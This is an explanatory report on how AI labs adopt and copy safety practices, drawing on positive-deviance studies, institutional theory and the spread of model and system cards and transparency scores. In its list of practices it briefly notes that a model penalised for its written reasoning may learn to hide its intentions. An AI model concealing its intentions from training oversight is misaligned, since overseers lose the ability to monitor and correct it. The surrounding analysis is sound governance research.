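# How AI safety practices spread between companies: documented cases

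## What positive deviance is and how it can be studied in AI labs

Positive deviance means doing markedly better than peers who have similar resources and constraints. The term also refers to a method of finding people who do better, studying what they do differently, and helping others adopt it. Aid workers built a programme against child malnutrition on this idea in Vietnam in the early 1990s, and health researchers later adapted it for hospitals. The method also suits the study of AI companies, because some adopted safety practices before any law required them to, and some of their competitors followed. Researchers can study case by case who moved first, what the others copied, and whether anyone's behaviour changed.

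### The Vietnam nutrition project

In December 1990 Jerry and Monique Sternin arrived in Hanoi to open an office for the charity Save the Children. About two-thirds of Vietnamese children under five were malnourished, and gains from earlier feeding programmes had usually faded once the programmes ended. A government official gave the couple six months to show results. *Combating Malnutrition in the Land of a Thousand Rice Fields* (Singhal, Sternin and Durá, 2009) reports that the Sternins turned to the work of Marian Zeitlin, a nutrition researcher at Tufts University who had asked why some children in poor households were better nourished than others.

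The Sternins began in four villages in Thanh Hóa province, south of Hanoi. Volunteers weighed about 2,000 children under three in three and a half days. *The Positive Deviance approach to malnutrition* (Eldridge, 2013) reports that more than 1,200 were malnourished. The Sternins then asked whether any of the well-nourished children came from very poor families. Some did, and villagers visited six of these families in each village.

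The parents in those households collected tiny shrimps and crabs from the rice paddies and added them to the children's meals, along with sweet potato greens. Anyone could gather these foods, but most villagers thought them unsuitable for small children. The same parents fed their children three or four times a day instead of the customary two. They also made sure the children ate the food, and washed the children's hands before and after meals.

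*Hearth Nutrition Model*, an evaluation edited by Wollinka, Keeley and colleagues (1997), describes a comparison that the teams added in later communes. They ranked households by rice production, then visited four from the poorest group whose child was a normal weight and two from the wealthy group whose child was severely underweight. The wealthy households showed that money alone did not determine how well a child ate.

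The Sternins expected posters and household visits to meet resistance, so the project had people practise the habits. For two weeks the mothers or other carers of malnourished children met in a neighbour's house, cooked together and fed the children an extra meal. To be admitted, each family had to gather and bring a handful of shellfish or greens. Volunteers weighed the children at the start and the end, and those who had not gained weight came back for another round.

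The most commonly quoted result, a 74% fall in severe malnutrition among participating children under three, appears in Marsh, Schroeder and colleagues (2004), *The power of positive deviance*, which both Sternins co-wrote. It matches the evaluation of four other communes between 1993 and 1995, where the share of severely malnourished children fell from 23% to 6%, and does not describe the first four villages. That evaluation had no comparison group. The programme there also dewormed the children every six months, supplied fat, rice and eggs or tofu for the sessions, and lent laying hens to families whose children did not recover, so the fall cannot be credited to paddy shrimps alone. A separate survey by Vietnam's National Institute of Nutrition compared a programme area with a similar area nearby and found a 68% reduction in severe malnutrition.

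A randomised trial found a weaker effect. In *An integrated child nutrition intervention improved growth of younger, more malnourished children*, Schroeder, Pachon and colleagues (2002) followed 238 children for a year, half in six communes that received the programme and half in six matched communes that did not. Overall, the children in the programme did not grow significantly better, but those who were malnourished and no older than 15 months at the start did benefit. Over four months, their weight for age fell by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for similar children in the comparison communes. The researchers suggested that there was less malnutrition than they had expected, and that deworming in the comparison communes may have narrowed the gap. Marsh and colleagues later wrote of the same trial that the programme's children "grew better", which overstates the overall result,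 though they also reported better diets and fewer respiratory infections.

There is more encouraging evidence on whether the habits lasted. *Sustained positive deviant child care practices and their effects on child growth* (Mackintosh and Marsh, 2002) reports on follow-up visits three and four years after Save the Children had left. Younger siblings who had never attended a session were about 0.6 standard deviations heavier for their age than children in a neighbouring community. The sample was small, at 46 households against 25.

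Results from other countries vary. *Effectiveness of Positive Deviance Approach to Reduce Malnutrition among under Five Children* summarises an Ethiopian study of 1,125 children, in which those in the programme gained both height and weight faster than a control group. *Evaluation of mobile phone‐based Positive Deviance Hearth child undernutrition*, a randomised trial in Cambodia by Young and colleagues, found modest gains in weight after three months and none in height. After a year, the gains remained only in the group where phone calls had replaced most of the face-to-face visits. The approach can work, but its effect is probably smaller than the early counts suggested. Those counts came largely from the people who ran the programme, just as much of the evidence about AI companies comes from the companies themselves.

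### The version for hospitals

Bradley, Curry and colleagues (2009), in *Research in action*, turned the village method into a research design with four steps:

- find the organisations that consistently do exceptionally well on some measure
- study them closely and form hypotheses about why
- test the hypotheses statistically on a larger sample
- work with likely adopters to spread what holds up.

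Their worked example is the treatment of heart attacks. Patients with one severe type of heart attack need doctors to reopen a blocked artery quickly, and American guidelines set a target of 90 minutes from arrival at the hospital. In 2004 and 2005, fewer than half of these patients were treated within that time. Using a national registry, the researchers found about 35 hospitals whose median time over their last 50 cases was 90 minutes or less. They visited those that had improved most, interviewed 122 staff, and stopped after 11 hospitals, when further visits no longer produced new hypotheses.

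Next they surveyed 365 randomly selected hospitals and compared the answers with treatment times. Hospitals that summoned the whole team with a single call were 14 minutes faster, other things being equal. Those that summoned it based on a heart tracing taken in the ambulance were 15 minutes faster, and those that let emergency physicians summon it without waiting for a cardiologist were eight minutes faster. These effect sizes are estimates based on correlations across hundreds of hospitals.

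For the last step, 38 professional associations and agencies backed a national campaign, and about 1,000 of the 1,400 hospitals that perform the procedure joined it. By 2008 about 75% of patients got treatment in time. It is hard to say how much of that the campaign caused, because the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, was beginning to publish hospitals' results and attach modest payments to them. This gave hospitals a reason to speed up even if they had never heard of the 11 outliers. Such an event is called a common cause because it leads several organisations to adopt the same practice independently, which can look like copying.

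Baxter, Taylor and colleagues (2015) reviewed 37 papers from 22 projects in *What methods are used to apply positive deviance within healthcare organisations?* They found that most projects stopped after the second step, having proposed why the best performers did well but not tested the explanation. Only Bradley's group had tested its hypotheses on a larger and more representative sample. Seven projects studied only high performers, so they couldn't tell whether poor performers did the same things. One project counted 40% of its sample as positive deviants, although the term is meant for exceptional performers.

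### Where the method strains in AI labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Bradley and colleagues say that their design needs agreed and accessible measures of performance, variation between organisations, openness about how the best ones succeed, and a large sample for statistical analysis. Frontier labs certainly vary, but the other three conditions are hard to meet.

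AI safety has no measure like a hospital's treatment time, which doctors accept and which bears directly on survival. The worst outcomes are rare or have not happened, companies disclose incidents unevenly, and each company chooses many of its own tests. Outsiders can grade the policies that labs publish. They can also calculate a peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found at any of its peers on every criterion. But these grades measure documents rather than harm avoided. Researchers therefore have to identify unusual labs by what they did, such as being first to hold back a model or to publish a certain kind of report. Researchers in Vietnam worked in the opposite order, weighing children to find the healthy ones before anyone knew what their parents cooked. A lab that adopts a practice early is a deviant, but calling it a positive one requires a separate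 argument that the practice reduces harm, and that argument may fail.

Differences in resources are a further difficulty. In a talk on the method, Jerry Sternin stressed that the positive deviant has "exactly the same resources" as the neighbour who does worse. Labs differ widely in money, computing power, staff and customers, so the same practice is harder for some than for others. A large company can keep a team of testers busy for months when a small one cannot. But holding back a model can be easier for a small company if few customers are waiting for it. The Vietnamese visits to wealthy families suggest a partial check. If a richer lab lacks a practice that a poorer one keeps up, a shortage of money does not explain the difference.

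Studying the second step closely requires access to the organisations. Bradley and colleagues walked through the hospitals and recorded interviews with everyone involved, and they warn that the method is unlikely to yield much where organisations guard their strategies as trade secrets. AI companies do guard theirs, so outsiders mostly have to work from what the companies publish, with some help from former employees, independent testers and the occasional court or regulatory filing. A company may publish a promise because it has changed its behaviour, or instead of changing it. Uptake is the adoption of a practice that changes what a company does and requires it to give something up. Imitation is the adoption of the name or the document without that change, and telling the two apart takes specific tests.

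The third step fails because there are too few frontier labs. Suppose there are ten, five of which follow some practice, and that four of those five avoid a serious incident over a given period while only one of the other five does. If the practice made no difference, a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would still occur by chance about one time in five (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.21). Even this overstates the evidence, because the test treats the labs as independent when they hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and answer to some of the same governments.

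Studying only the practices that caught on can also mislead researchers. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, showed how this happens to people who learn from successful firms. If a risky strategy makes half of the firms that try it rich and bankrupts the other half, it may be worth nothing on average. But the bankrupt firms disappear, so anyone who looks at the survivors sees a strategy that goes with success. Similarly, if every surviving safety practice began with a public announcement, announcements will look like the reason for survival. Checking this requires counting the announced practices that companies later dropped.

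Labs carry out the fourth step, spreading the practice, themselves. In Vietnam and in the American hospitals, somebody organised the spread of the better habits. Among AI companies, practices spread without an organiser when rivals copy them, employees take them to new jobs, customers ask for them or legislators write them into law. A study of AI labs therefore examines the spread itself, and the main danger is mistaking a common cause for copying. Two labs may publish similar policies in the same month because one read the other's draft, or because both had promised the same government that they would.

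For AI labs, the method yields traced histories rather than effect sizes. Nobody can measure the effect of a written safety policy as Bradley's team measured the 14-minute effect of a single phone call. Researchers can establish which company acted first and under what pressure, when others followed, whether they borrowed its wording or its substance, and what they gave up to do so. They can also look for reinforcement, where one practice makes another easier to adopt, more credible or harder to abandon. This is a recognised use of unusual cases. *Positive deviance cases* reports a consensus among methodologists that such cases serve best for discovery and can show how a particular cause produced high performance. A history of this kind can make one explanation much more likely than another, but it cannot show how large the effect would be at the next company.

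### The practices and the choice of cases

The practices with a history worth tracing are these.

- A model card is a short standard document on a model's intended use, test results and limits; a system card is the longer safety report that a frontier lab publishes with a major model.
- Staged release means releasing a model in steps, by size or by group of users, and watching for harm between steps, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.
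- Red teaming is a deliberate attempt by testers, from inside or outside the company, to make a system fail or do harm so that the company can fix the faults.
- A bug bounty is a standing offer of payment to outsiders who report a fault.
- A scaling policy, also called a safety framework, is a company's published set of rules tying stronger safeguards to stronger model capabilities, usually through capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the stronger safeguards fall due.
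- A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready.
- Safeguards against biological misuse are measures that make it harder for someone to get a model's help in producing a biological weapon.
- Not penalising written reasoning means that a company does not punish a model in training for what it writes while working through a problem, because a model trained that way may learn to hide its intentions.
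- Restricted access means giving a model that is highly skilled at hacking only to selected users, chiefly people who defend computer systems.

This report covers practices that at least one company adopted before the law required them and that have enough dated public material to show who moved first. The need for public material favours practices that companies like to announce, and it misses anything a lab did well but kept private. The report also includes practices that did not last. Several companies later loosened their scaling policies, including promises to pause, and these retreats count as cases equally with the practices that spread.

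## How to tell real uptake from imitation

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta publish scaling policies with similar names, such as Frontier Safety Framework and Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The 2026 paper *The Conscience Fallacy* cites versions dated between April 2025 and October 2026. Nobody can tell from the titles whether these companies changed how they work or only wrote a policy. Sociologists have studied the same problem in schools, railways and chemical firms since the 1970s.

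### Why organisations in one field grow alike

The standard account comes from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, whose 1983 paper *The Iron Cage Revisited* asked why organisations in the same field are so similar. Earlier theorists had mostly answered that similar conditions reward similar ways of working. DiMaggio and Powell argued that organisations also adapt to what others expect of them, and described three pressures that push organisations in the same direction. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews the research that followed.

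Coercive pressure comes from the state or from anyone else the organisation depends on, such as a customer who buys only from certified suppliers. In September 2025, for example, California passed a law requiring large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks.

Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, since managers who do not know what works tend to copy peers who look successful. Researchers have traced such copying through shared board members and executives who change employers. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a study of one large bank that chose to copy prestigious firms and firms from which it had recruited executives. AI labs seem likely to behave similarly, because nobody knows which safeguards will be enough and staff often move between companies.

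Normative pressure comes from shared professional training. People bring the methods and standards they learned to whichever organisation hires them. Two labs may therefore start testing their models in the same way because their researchers studied together, even though neither lab has looked at what the other does.

These pressures can lead organisations to adopt a practice even if it doesn't work. The rate of adoption is also a poor guide to how seriously organisations take a practice. Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out that organisations may all adopt a new structure only because the state subsidises it. They also note that few studies have checked whether organisations under these pressures become more alike.

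### Structure kept for show

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that an organisation's formal structure (its offices, policies, programmes and procedures) can be a poor description of its work. Organisations adopt these structures partly because regulators, funders and the public regard them as marks of a proper organisation. Adoption brings legitimacy and resources even if it doesn't improve the work.

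Meyer and Rowan argued that when the structure an organisation is expected to have gets in the way of its work, the organisation keeps both and loosens the connection between them. They called this decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals and avoid looking closely. They state goals vaguely, stop collecting data on results, and turn inspections into formalities. Organisations in the same field can then look much the same on paper while doing quite different things.

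Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling, the separation of formal structure from daily work, most where outsiders find the product hard to judge. A buyer or a government can inspect a car, but a school's teaching is much harder to assess. AI safety is more like teaching, because it has no agreed measure of success. Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. Staff often believe in the formal structure and work hard to get good results even when their daily work departs from it, so a company can imitate a practice in good faith.

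Their paper was theoretical, but later researchers supplied cases, several of which Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe. When Swedish Rail introduced a radical reform, its managers expected near chaos and were surprised that the trains and their supervisors carried on almost as before. Among American companies that introduced long-term pay plans for chief executives, late adopters were less likely than early ones to put the plans into effect. Share prices rose when companies announced an approved practice, whether or not they carried it out.

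The closest parallel to AI labs' safety practices is Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association launched in October 1989 (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). Public confidence in the industry had collapsed, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The association required all of its roughly 180 members to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The codes called for continuing reductions in waste but didn't set an amount. Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and the association had expelled no members for falling short.

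King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), which covers Lenox's analysis of 1,500 companies, reports that members of the programme reduced pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. Firms with poor records may have had more reason to join, so this does not prove that the programme slowed its members' progress. But an outsider could learn little about a firm's conduct from its membership.

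### Six tests

A safety practice has spread from one AI company to another only if the second company got it from the first and changed its behaviour as a result. The first two tests below help show where the practice came from, and the other four help show whether the company really adopted it.

| Test | What would pass | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Order in time and acknowledged borrowing | The company adopted the practice after a peer did, and it credits the peer, reuses the peer's distinctive terms or hired people who had built the practice there | The company was already working on the practice, or the two versions share nothing but a subject |
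| Exclusion of a common cause | The company acted before the law, scandal or government request that affected everyone, or borrowed features that the event did not call for | Several companies acted soon after the same event, and each did only what the event called for |
| Cost borne | The company gave up money, time, staff or computing power that an imitator would have kept | The company paid for little beyond writing and publicity |
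| A decision that came out differently | Records show a release, training run or contract that the company changed because of the practice | Every known decision matches what the company would have done anyway |
| Survival when the practice became inconvenient | The company kept to the practice when a rival moved ahead or revenue was at stake | The company dropped, narrowed or reinterpreted the practice shortly before it would have applied |
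| Confirmation by someone outside the company | A person or body with access, whom the company does not control, reports that the practice takes place | The only evidence is the company's own account |

A company can fail the tests of timing and common cause and still take the practice seriously. It is then an independent adopter, and its history is not evidence that practices spread. A company can also credit a rival and borrow its wording without changing what it does. In the chemical industry, the number of firms that adopted Responsible Care is almost no evidence that firms learned from each other, because the industry association required its members to adopt it and the whole industry was reacting to the same loss of public trust.

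The test of cost comes from the theory of signals in international relations. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that a person who has reason to bluff cannot prove their resolve just by declaring it. They can prove it by taking a step whose cost would deter someone less resolved. Some costs are sunk, meaning that the sender incurs them immediately and cannot recover them. The other classic kind is tying hands, where the sender makes a promise and incurs a cost only if they break it. A published safety policy is mostly of this second kind, so its value as evidence depends on whether anybody would penalize the company for breaking it.

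A 2023 brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied four kinds of costly signal from the scholarly literature to AI: sunk costs, tying hands, instalment costs and reducible costs. Instalment costs fall due in the future, such as the cost of continued checks on a system. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can offset them over time, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret. The brief's examples include Anthropic's decision to delay its Claude chatbot until another company had released a similarly capable product. In such a case, it is difficult for an observer to establish whether the company delayed for the stated reason or because the product was unready.

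A company can put a lot of effort into a safety practice without letting it affect decisions. It might spend months testing each model and then release every one on schedule, whatever the results. The most useful record is therefore one made before the results were known, such as a planned launch date that the company later moved, together with its reasons for moving it. Such records rarely become public, so a lack of known decisions is weaker evidence of imitation than a documented refusal to act on a bad result.

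Whether a practice survives can be tested only when keeping it would hurt the company. If a company has promised to stop training at some level of danger and no model has come near that level, the promise has not been tested. When a test does come, an observer has to compare successive versions of the policy, because companies do not always disclose their revisions. A revision may be a retreat, or the company may have learned that the rule was badly designed. The timing of the revision and whether it weakens the rule help to distinguish the two. Loosening a rule a few weeks before it would have delayed a product is more suspicious than replacing it with an equally strict one.

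Outside confirmation matters because an organisation that decouples, adopting a practice formally without carrying it out, has good reason to avoid inspection. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that companies decouple less when they have close ties to a government that may be watching them, and that companies that do not carry out a promised change tend to proclaim it most fervently. But an inspector can confirm that a procedure exists without showing that it helps. From 2005 Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, required members to obtain third-party certification. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared 1,136 participating and non-participating chemical plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of certification on the probability or severity of accidents.

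An organisation can also carry out a practice in full and still miss its purpose, so a company could pass all six tests with a practice that does little good. Boxenbaum and Jonsson give the example of a university that faithfully runs a quality-monitoring system that measures quality poorly. Similarly, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that companies' training methods and red teaming cannot guarantee that a model is safe, because no set of tests covers everything a general-purpose model might do. In their view, these practices still made claims of safety acceptable to the public.

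### A worked example

The following example is illustrative. Its probabilities are assumptions and describe no real company.

An observer begins with a 50% probability that a company's adoption of a scaling policy is real. The company publishes the policy. Suppose that 95% of real adopters would do this, but so would 80% of imitators, since a published document is most of what an imitator wants. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

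(0.50 × 0.95) ÷ (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.80) = 0.475 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 0.54

Publication has moved the estimate from 50% to about 54%. The company then holds back a product because of the policy. Suppose that 30% of real adopters would do so over the period in question, and 3% of imitators:

(0.543 × 0.30) ÷ (0.543 × 0.30 + 0.457 × 0.03) ≈ 0.163 ÷ 0.177 ≈ 0.92

The estimate is now about 92%. Each step changes it according to the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 95 to 80, or about 1.2, for publication and 30 to 3, or 10, for the held-back product. Most real adopters in this example never hold back a product, but doing so is strong evidence of real adoption because imitators hardly ever do it. Publishing is easy for both kinds of company, so it barely helps tell them apart.

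The absence of a signal that is easy to send can be stronger evidence than its presence. If the company had published nothing, the likelihoods would have been 5% and 20%, and the estimate would have fallen from 50% to 20%. The absence of a signal that is hard to send is much weaker evidence, so if a company published its policy and then withheld nothing, the estimate would fall only from 54% to about 46%.

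The result depends heavily on the words "because of the policy". If companies often credit their policies for delays that had other causes, so that 15% of imitators would appear to hold back a product, the final estimate drops from 92% to about 70%. The result also depends on the starting estimate. The research on late adopters suggests less trust in a company that publishes only after all its rivals have, and an observer who began at 20% would finish at about 75%. The six tests are not all independent, so their results should not be multiplied as if they were. For example, a held-back product is both a cost and a changed decision, but it is one event and counts once.

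### When imitation turns into uptake

The tests describe a company at one time, and a company that starts by imitating may not stay that way. Once it publishes a promise, employees can cite it in internal arguments, critics can quote it, and a court or regulator can compare it with what the company did. On this view, even a hollow policy is worth having because it may later constrain the people who wrote it.

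There is some evidence from outside AI that practices adopted for show can become real. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe Lauren Edelman's research on American organisations that responded to equal employment law by creating offices and rules largely for show. The people who took the new jobs tried to do them properly, since "most individuals refuse to see themselves as only ceremonial props", as Boxenbaum and Jonsson put it, and practice eventually changed.

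*Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) used interviews and public documents to study the Equator Principles, a standard for managing the social and environmental harm of large projects that banks finance. It found that supporters at first cited the standard's rapid spread as a success, while critics questioned whether it affected what banks did. Banks answered by promising to build the standard into their work, indirectly admitting that they had not yet done so. Over time, both sides came to describe a gradual commitment. The researchers call their evidence that hypocrisy is a passing stage "tentative", and it is weaker still as evidence about lending because they studied what people said.

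A structure that exists only on paper can also do harm. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a company whose compliance programme did not control its sales staff. It made the company look respectable while unsound selling spread until it was too large to hide. King and Lenox similarly warn that a shared standard can act as a "smoke screen", because it makes careful and careless firms look alike. One possible reason for the different outcomes is that Edelman's employers were subject to a law and the banks had persistent critics, whereas the chemical firms at first assessed themselves. If so, companies come to keep a promise only when somebody has both the information and the standing to insist on it.

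To show that imitation has matured into real uptake at an AI company, a researcher would need a dated sequence of events. First, the company has a policy but ignores it when making decisions. Then an employee, critic or court invokes the policy, and the company changes a decision to its own disadvantage. Later, the company follows the policy without anyone having to complain. The researcher would also need to look at a similar company that faced the same criticism but had published no promise. If that company changed just as much, the criticism alone was probably enough to cause the change. If the first company responded to the complaint by weakening its promise, that would be evidence against real uptake.

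## Model cards and system cards

Nine researchers, eight of them at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). They noted that makers of electronic components publish datasheets showing how each part performs under different test conditions, while people who released AI models had no standard way to report such results. They asked developers to publish a one- or two-page card with every model. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, later built model cards into its pages. Frontier labs expanded them into longer system cards.

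### The original template

Mitchell and colleagues were mainly concerned about models that work well on average but badly for some people. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and later helped show that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. Because a single accuracy figure hides this kind of failure, the researchers wanted developers to break down their results by group, such as age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of groups. They noted that the US Food and Drug Administration had required something similar of clinical trials since 1998.

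"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a template with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions that might affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Under intended use, developers were also to list unsuitable uses, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys. Companies did not have to reveal proprietary training methods, and the paper acknowledged that a full description of the training data might be impossible.

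The two sample cards covered a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments, neither of which could plausibly help someone build a weapon. The template has a section on ethics but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations, which *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for reporting test results, identifies as a gap.

### How Hugging Face spread the form

Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face and in 2022 co-wrote its *Model Card Guidebook*. The guidebook came with an updated template, notes on how to complete each section, and a tool that lets people without programming skills create a card.

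Hugging Face's site design probably did more than the advice to spread model cards. Each model on the site has a folder of files, and the one called README.md is displayed as the model's card. Anyone who writes a few lines of instructions in that file has therefore published a model card. Hugging Face also recommends that developers use a button on the site that fills the file with the template's headings and placeholder text.

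The top of a Hugging Face model card holds metadata, or structured information such as the model's licence, language and training datasets. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that visitors can filter the site's models by these entries, so developers who want their models found have a reason to fill them in. Many software libraries add metadata automatically when a developer uploads a model. Cards remain optional, according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*.

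The share of Hugging Face models with a card has grown. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found non-empty cards for 39.62% of the 55,280 models on the site in July 2022. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found cards for 32,111 of 74,970 models in October 2022, or about 43% (the paper gives 44.2%, which does not match its own counts). The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

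In more recent counts, about two-thirds of models had cards. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found cards for 67.04% of 1.86 million models. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, found that 753,881 of 2,305,649 models had no card on 22 December 2025. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) instead reports that over 60% of models lack a card. The two-thirds figure is more likely to be right, because two teams reached it separately after trying to download every card on the site.

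Some of this growth came from software that generates cards automatically. Many models on Hugging Face are adapted from existing ones, and Laufer and colleagues found that about 30% of adapted models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". On average, an adapted model's card was about half as long as the card of the model it came from.

### What developers left out

Developers have described how they built a model much more often than what might go wrong with it. Liang and colleagues used keywords to identify sections in the 32,111 cards, and found a training section in 74.3% of them, but a limitations section in only 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. Only 2% covered environmental impact, and automated tools appear to have written most of those passages. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of cards had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation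 section.

Lang Oreamuno and colleagues sorted a random sample of 378 cards by hand and found that only one had a section on ethical considerations. Liang and colleagues found that developers who reported test results tended to give overall scores for a whole test set, which is the kind of reporting Mitchell and colleagues had designed the card to replace. By the definitions used for these cases, a card with neither results by group nor any account of risks is closer to imitation than to uptake.

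*Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2024) found that Hugging Face projects that reported evaluations were much more likely to document risks as well. The study covered 7,903 projects and controlled for differences such as the model's size and age and the developer's experience. Testing may reveal risks worth documenting, or careful developers may do both. Competition seems to discourage risk documentation. Among 789 models in the site's best-known public ranking of language models, those with higher scores were less likely to document their risks.

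Developers may also write cards to attract users. Liang and colleagues tested whether cards do this with 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee wrote a detailed card for each, which took 40 minutes on average. Weekly downloads of these models rose moderately from the three weeks before the change to the three weeks after, relative to 92 similar models whose cards stayed the same. This gives a developer with no interest in safety some reason to publish a card, so the existence of a card is weak evidence of the developer's motives.

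By 2026 nearly all popular models had a card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 and found cards for 498, of which 376 had safety-specific fields. Within this group, the developer predicted how much safety information a card contained, but the number of downloads did not. Meta and Google generally wrote more than Alibaba's Qwen team. Many of the safety passages were general disclaimers that a model might produce harmful content, with no description of how it had been tested. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that 12 of 18 popular cards it sampled discussed intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

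### From model card to system card

OpenAI adopted model cards early. The Hugging Face guidebook (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, 2022) lists model cards for OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and a "system card" for its image generator DALL-E 2. The newer name suits a document that covers both a model and the safeguards around it.

In July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including a promise to publish a report on every major release more powerful than the current state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote the commitment, under which the reports were to cover safety evaluations (including tests for dangerous capabilities), limitations that affect appropriate use, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The original card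 had covered limitations and bias. Dangerous capabilities and adversarial testing were largely new topics, and they account for much of the length of a current system card. Labs usually also describe their safeguards and, for their most capable models, say which capability thresholds the model may have reached.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card*, dated 8 July 2026, covers two voice models that can listen and speak at the same time, one for paying users and a smaller one for free users. OpenAI then summarizes the main points of its safety work for the launch, beginning with how it trained the models to respond safely. Mitchell and colleagues wrote for people choosing a model for a particular job, but OpenAI also uses its card to explain why it considered a product ready for the public.

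Labs now often spread this information over several documents. In November 2025 OpenAI published *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, which refers readers to the earlier GPT-5 card for most of the safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites a separate report that Google DeepMind wrote on Gemini 3 Pro under its scaling policy. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports alongside its system cards. Test results are even more scattered, appearing in leaderboards, model cards, papers and company blogs, and readers cannot reliably compare them. To address this, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that gathers 101,843 results for 5,816 models into one format.

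### Why transparency scores rose and then fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures disclosure more broadly. It scores the developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, each worth one point. These cover what a system card usually contains and much that it usually omits, such as the sources of training data, the pay of data workers and the energy used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives results for all three editions.

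| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 |

The 2024 rise came largely from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked each company to submit a report. Companies used these reports to publish information they had never disclosed, covering 16.6 indicators on average. They released it because the researchers had sent them a list of questions and were going to publish the scores.

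The 2025 edition used rewritten indicators, some of them harder to satisfy than before, and included four companies for the first time. All four scored low: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14. Because the indicators were harder, it is impossible to say how much of each drop in score reflects greater secrecy, but some companies did stop disclosing information. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

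The index also shows how far companies lag behind what their peers already do. In 2023, a company that satisfied every indicator met by at least one company would have scored 82, but the highest actual score was 54. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect the priority a company gives to transparency. Lack of money does not explain the gap, since in 2025 AI21 Labs scored 66 while a group of seven that included Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI averaged 36. The type of customer may matter too, since the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses.

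### Late and missing cards in 2025

Google, where the model card began, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one. Google described the model as its most capable yet, so the release almost certainly fell under the White House pledge. The company had made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The newsletter Transformer said the omission mattered because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models might soon help people build biological weapons, and outsiders could not tell whether Google's supposedly better model carried the same risk.

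Google told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". According to a summary of TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Google considered the release "experimental" and planned to publish the model card later. Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had gone back on its commitments. A longer report followed in late June.

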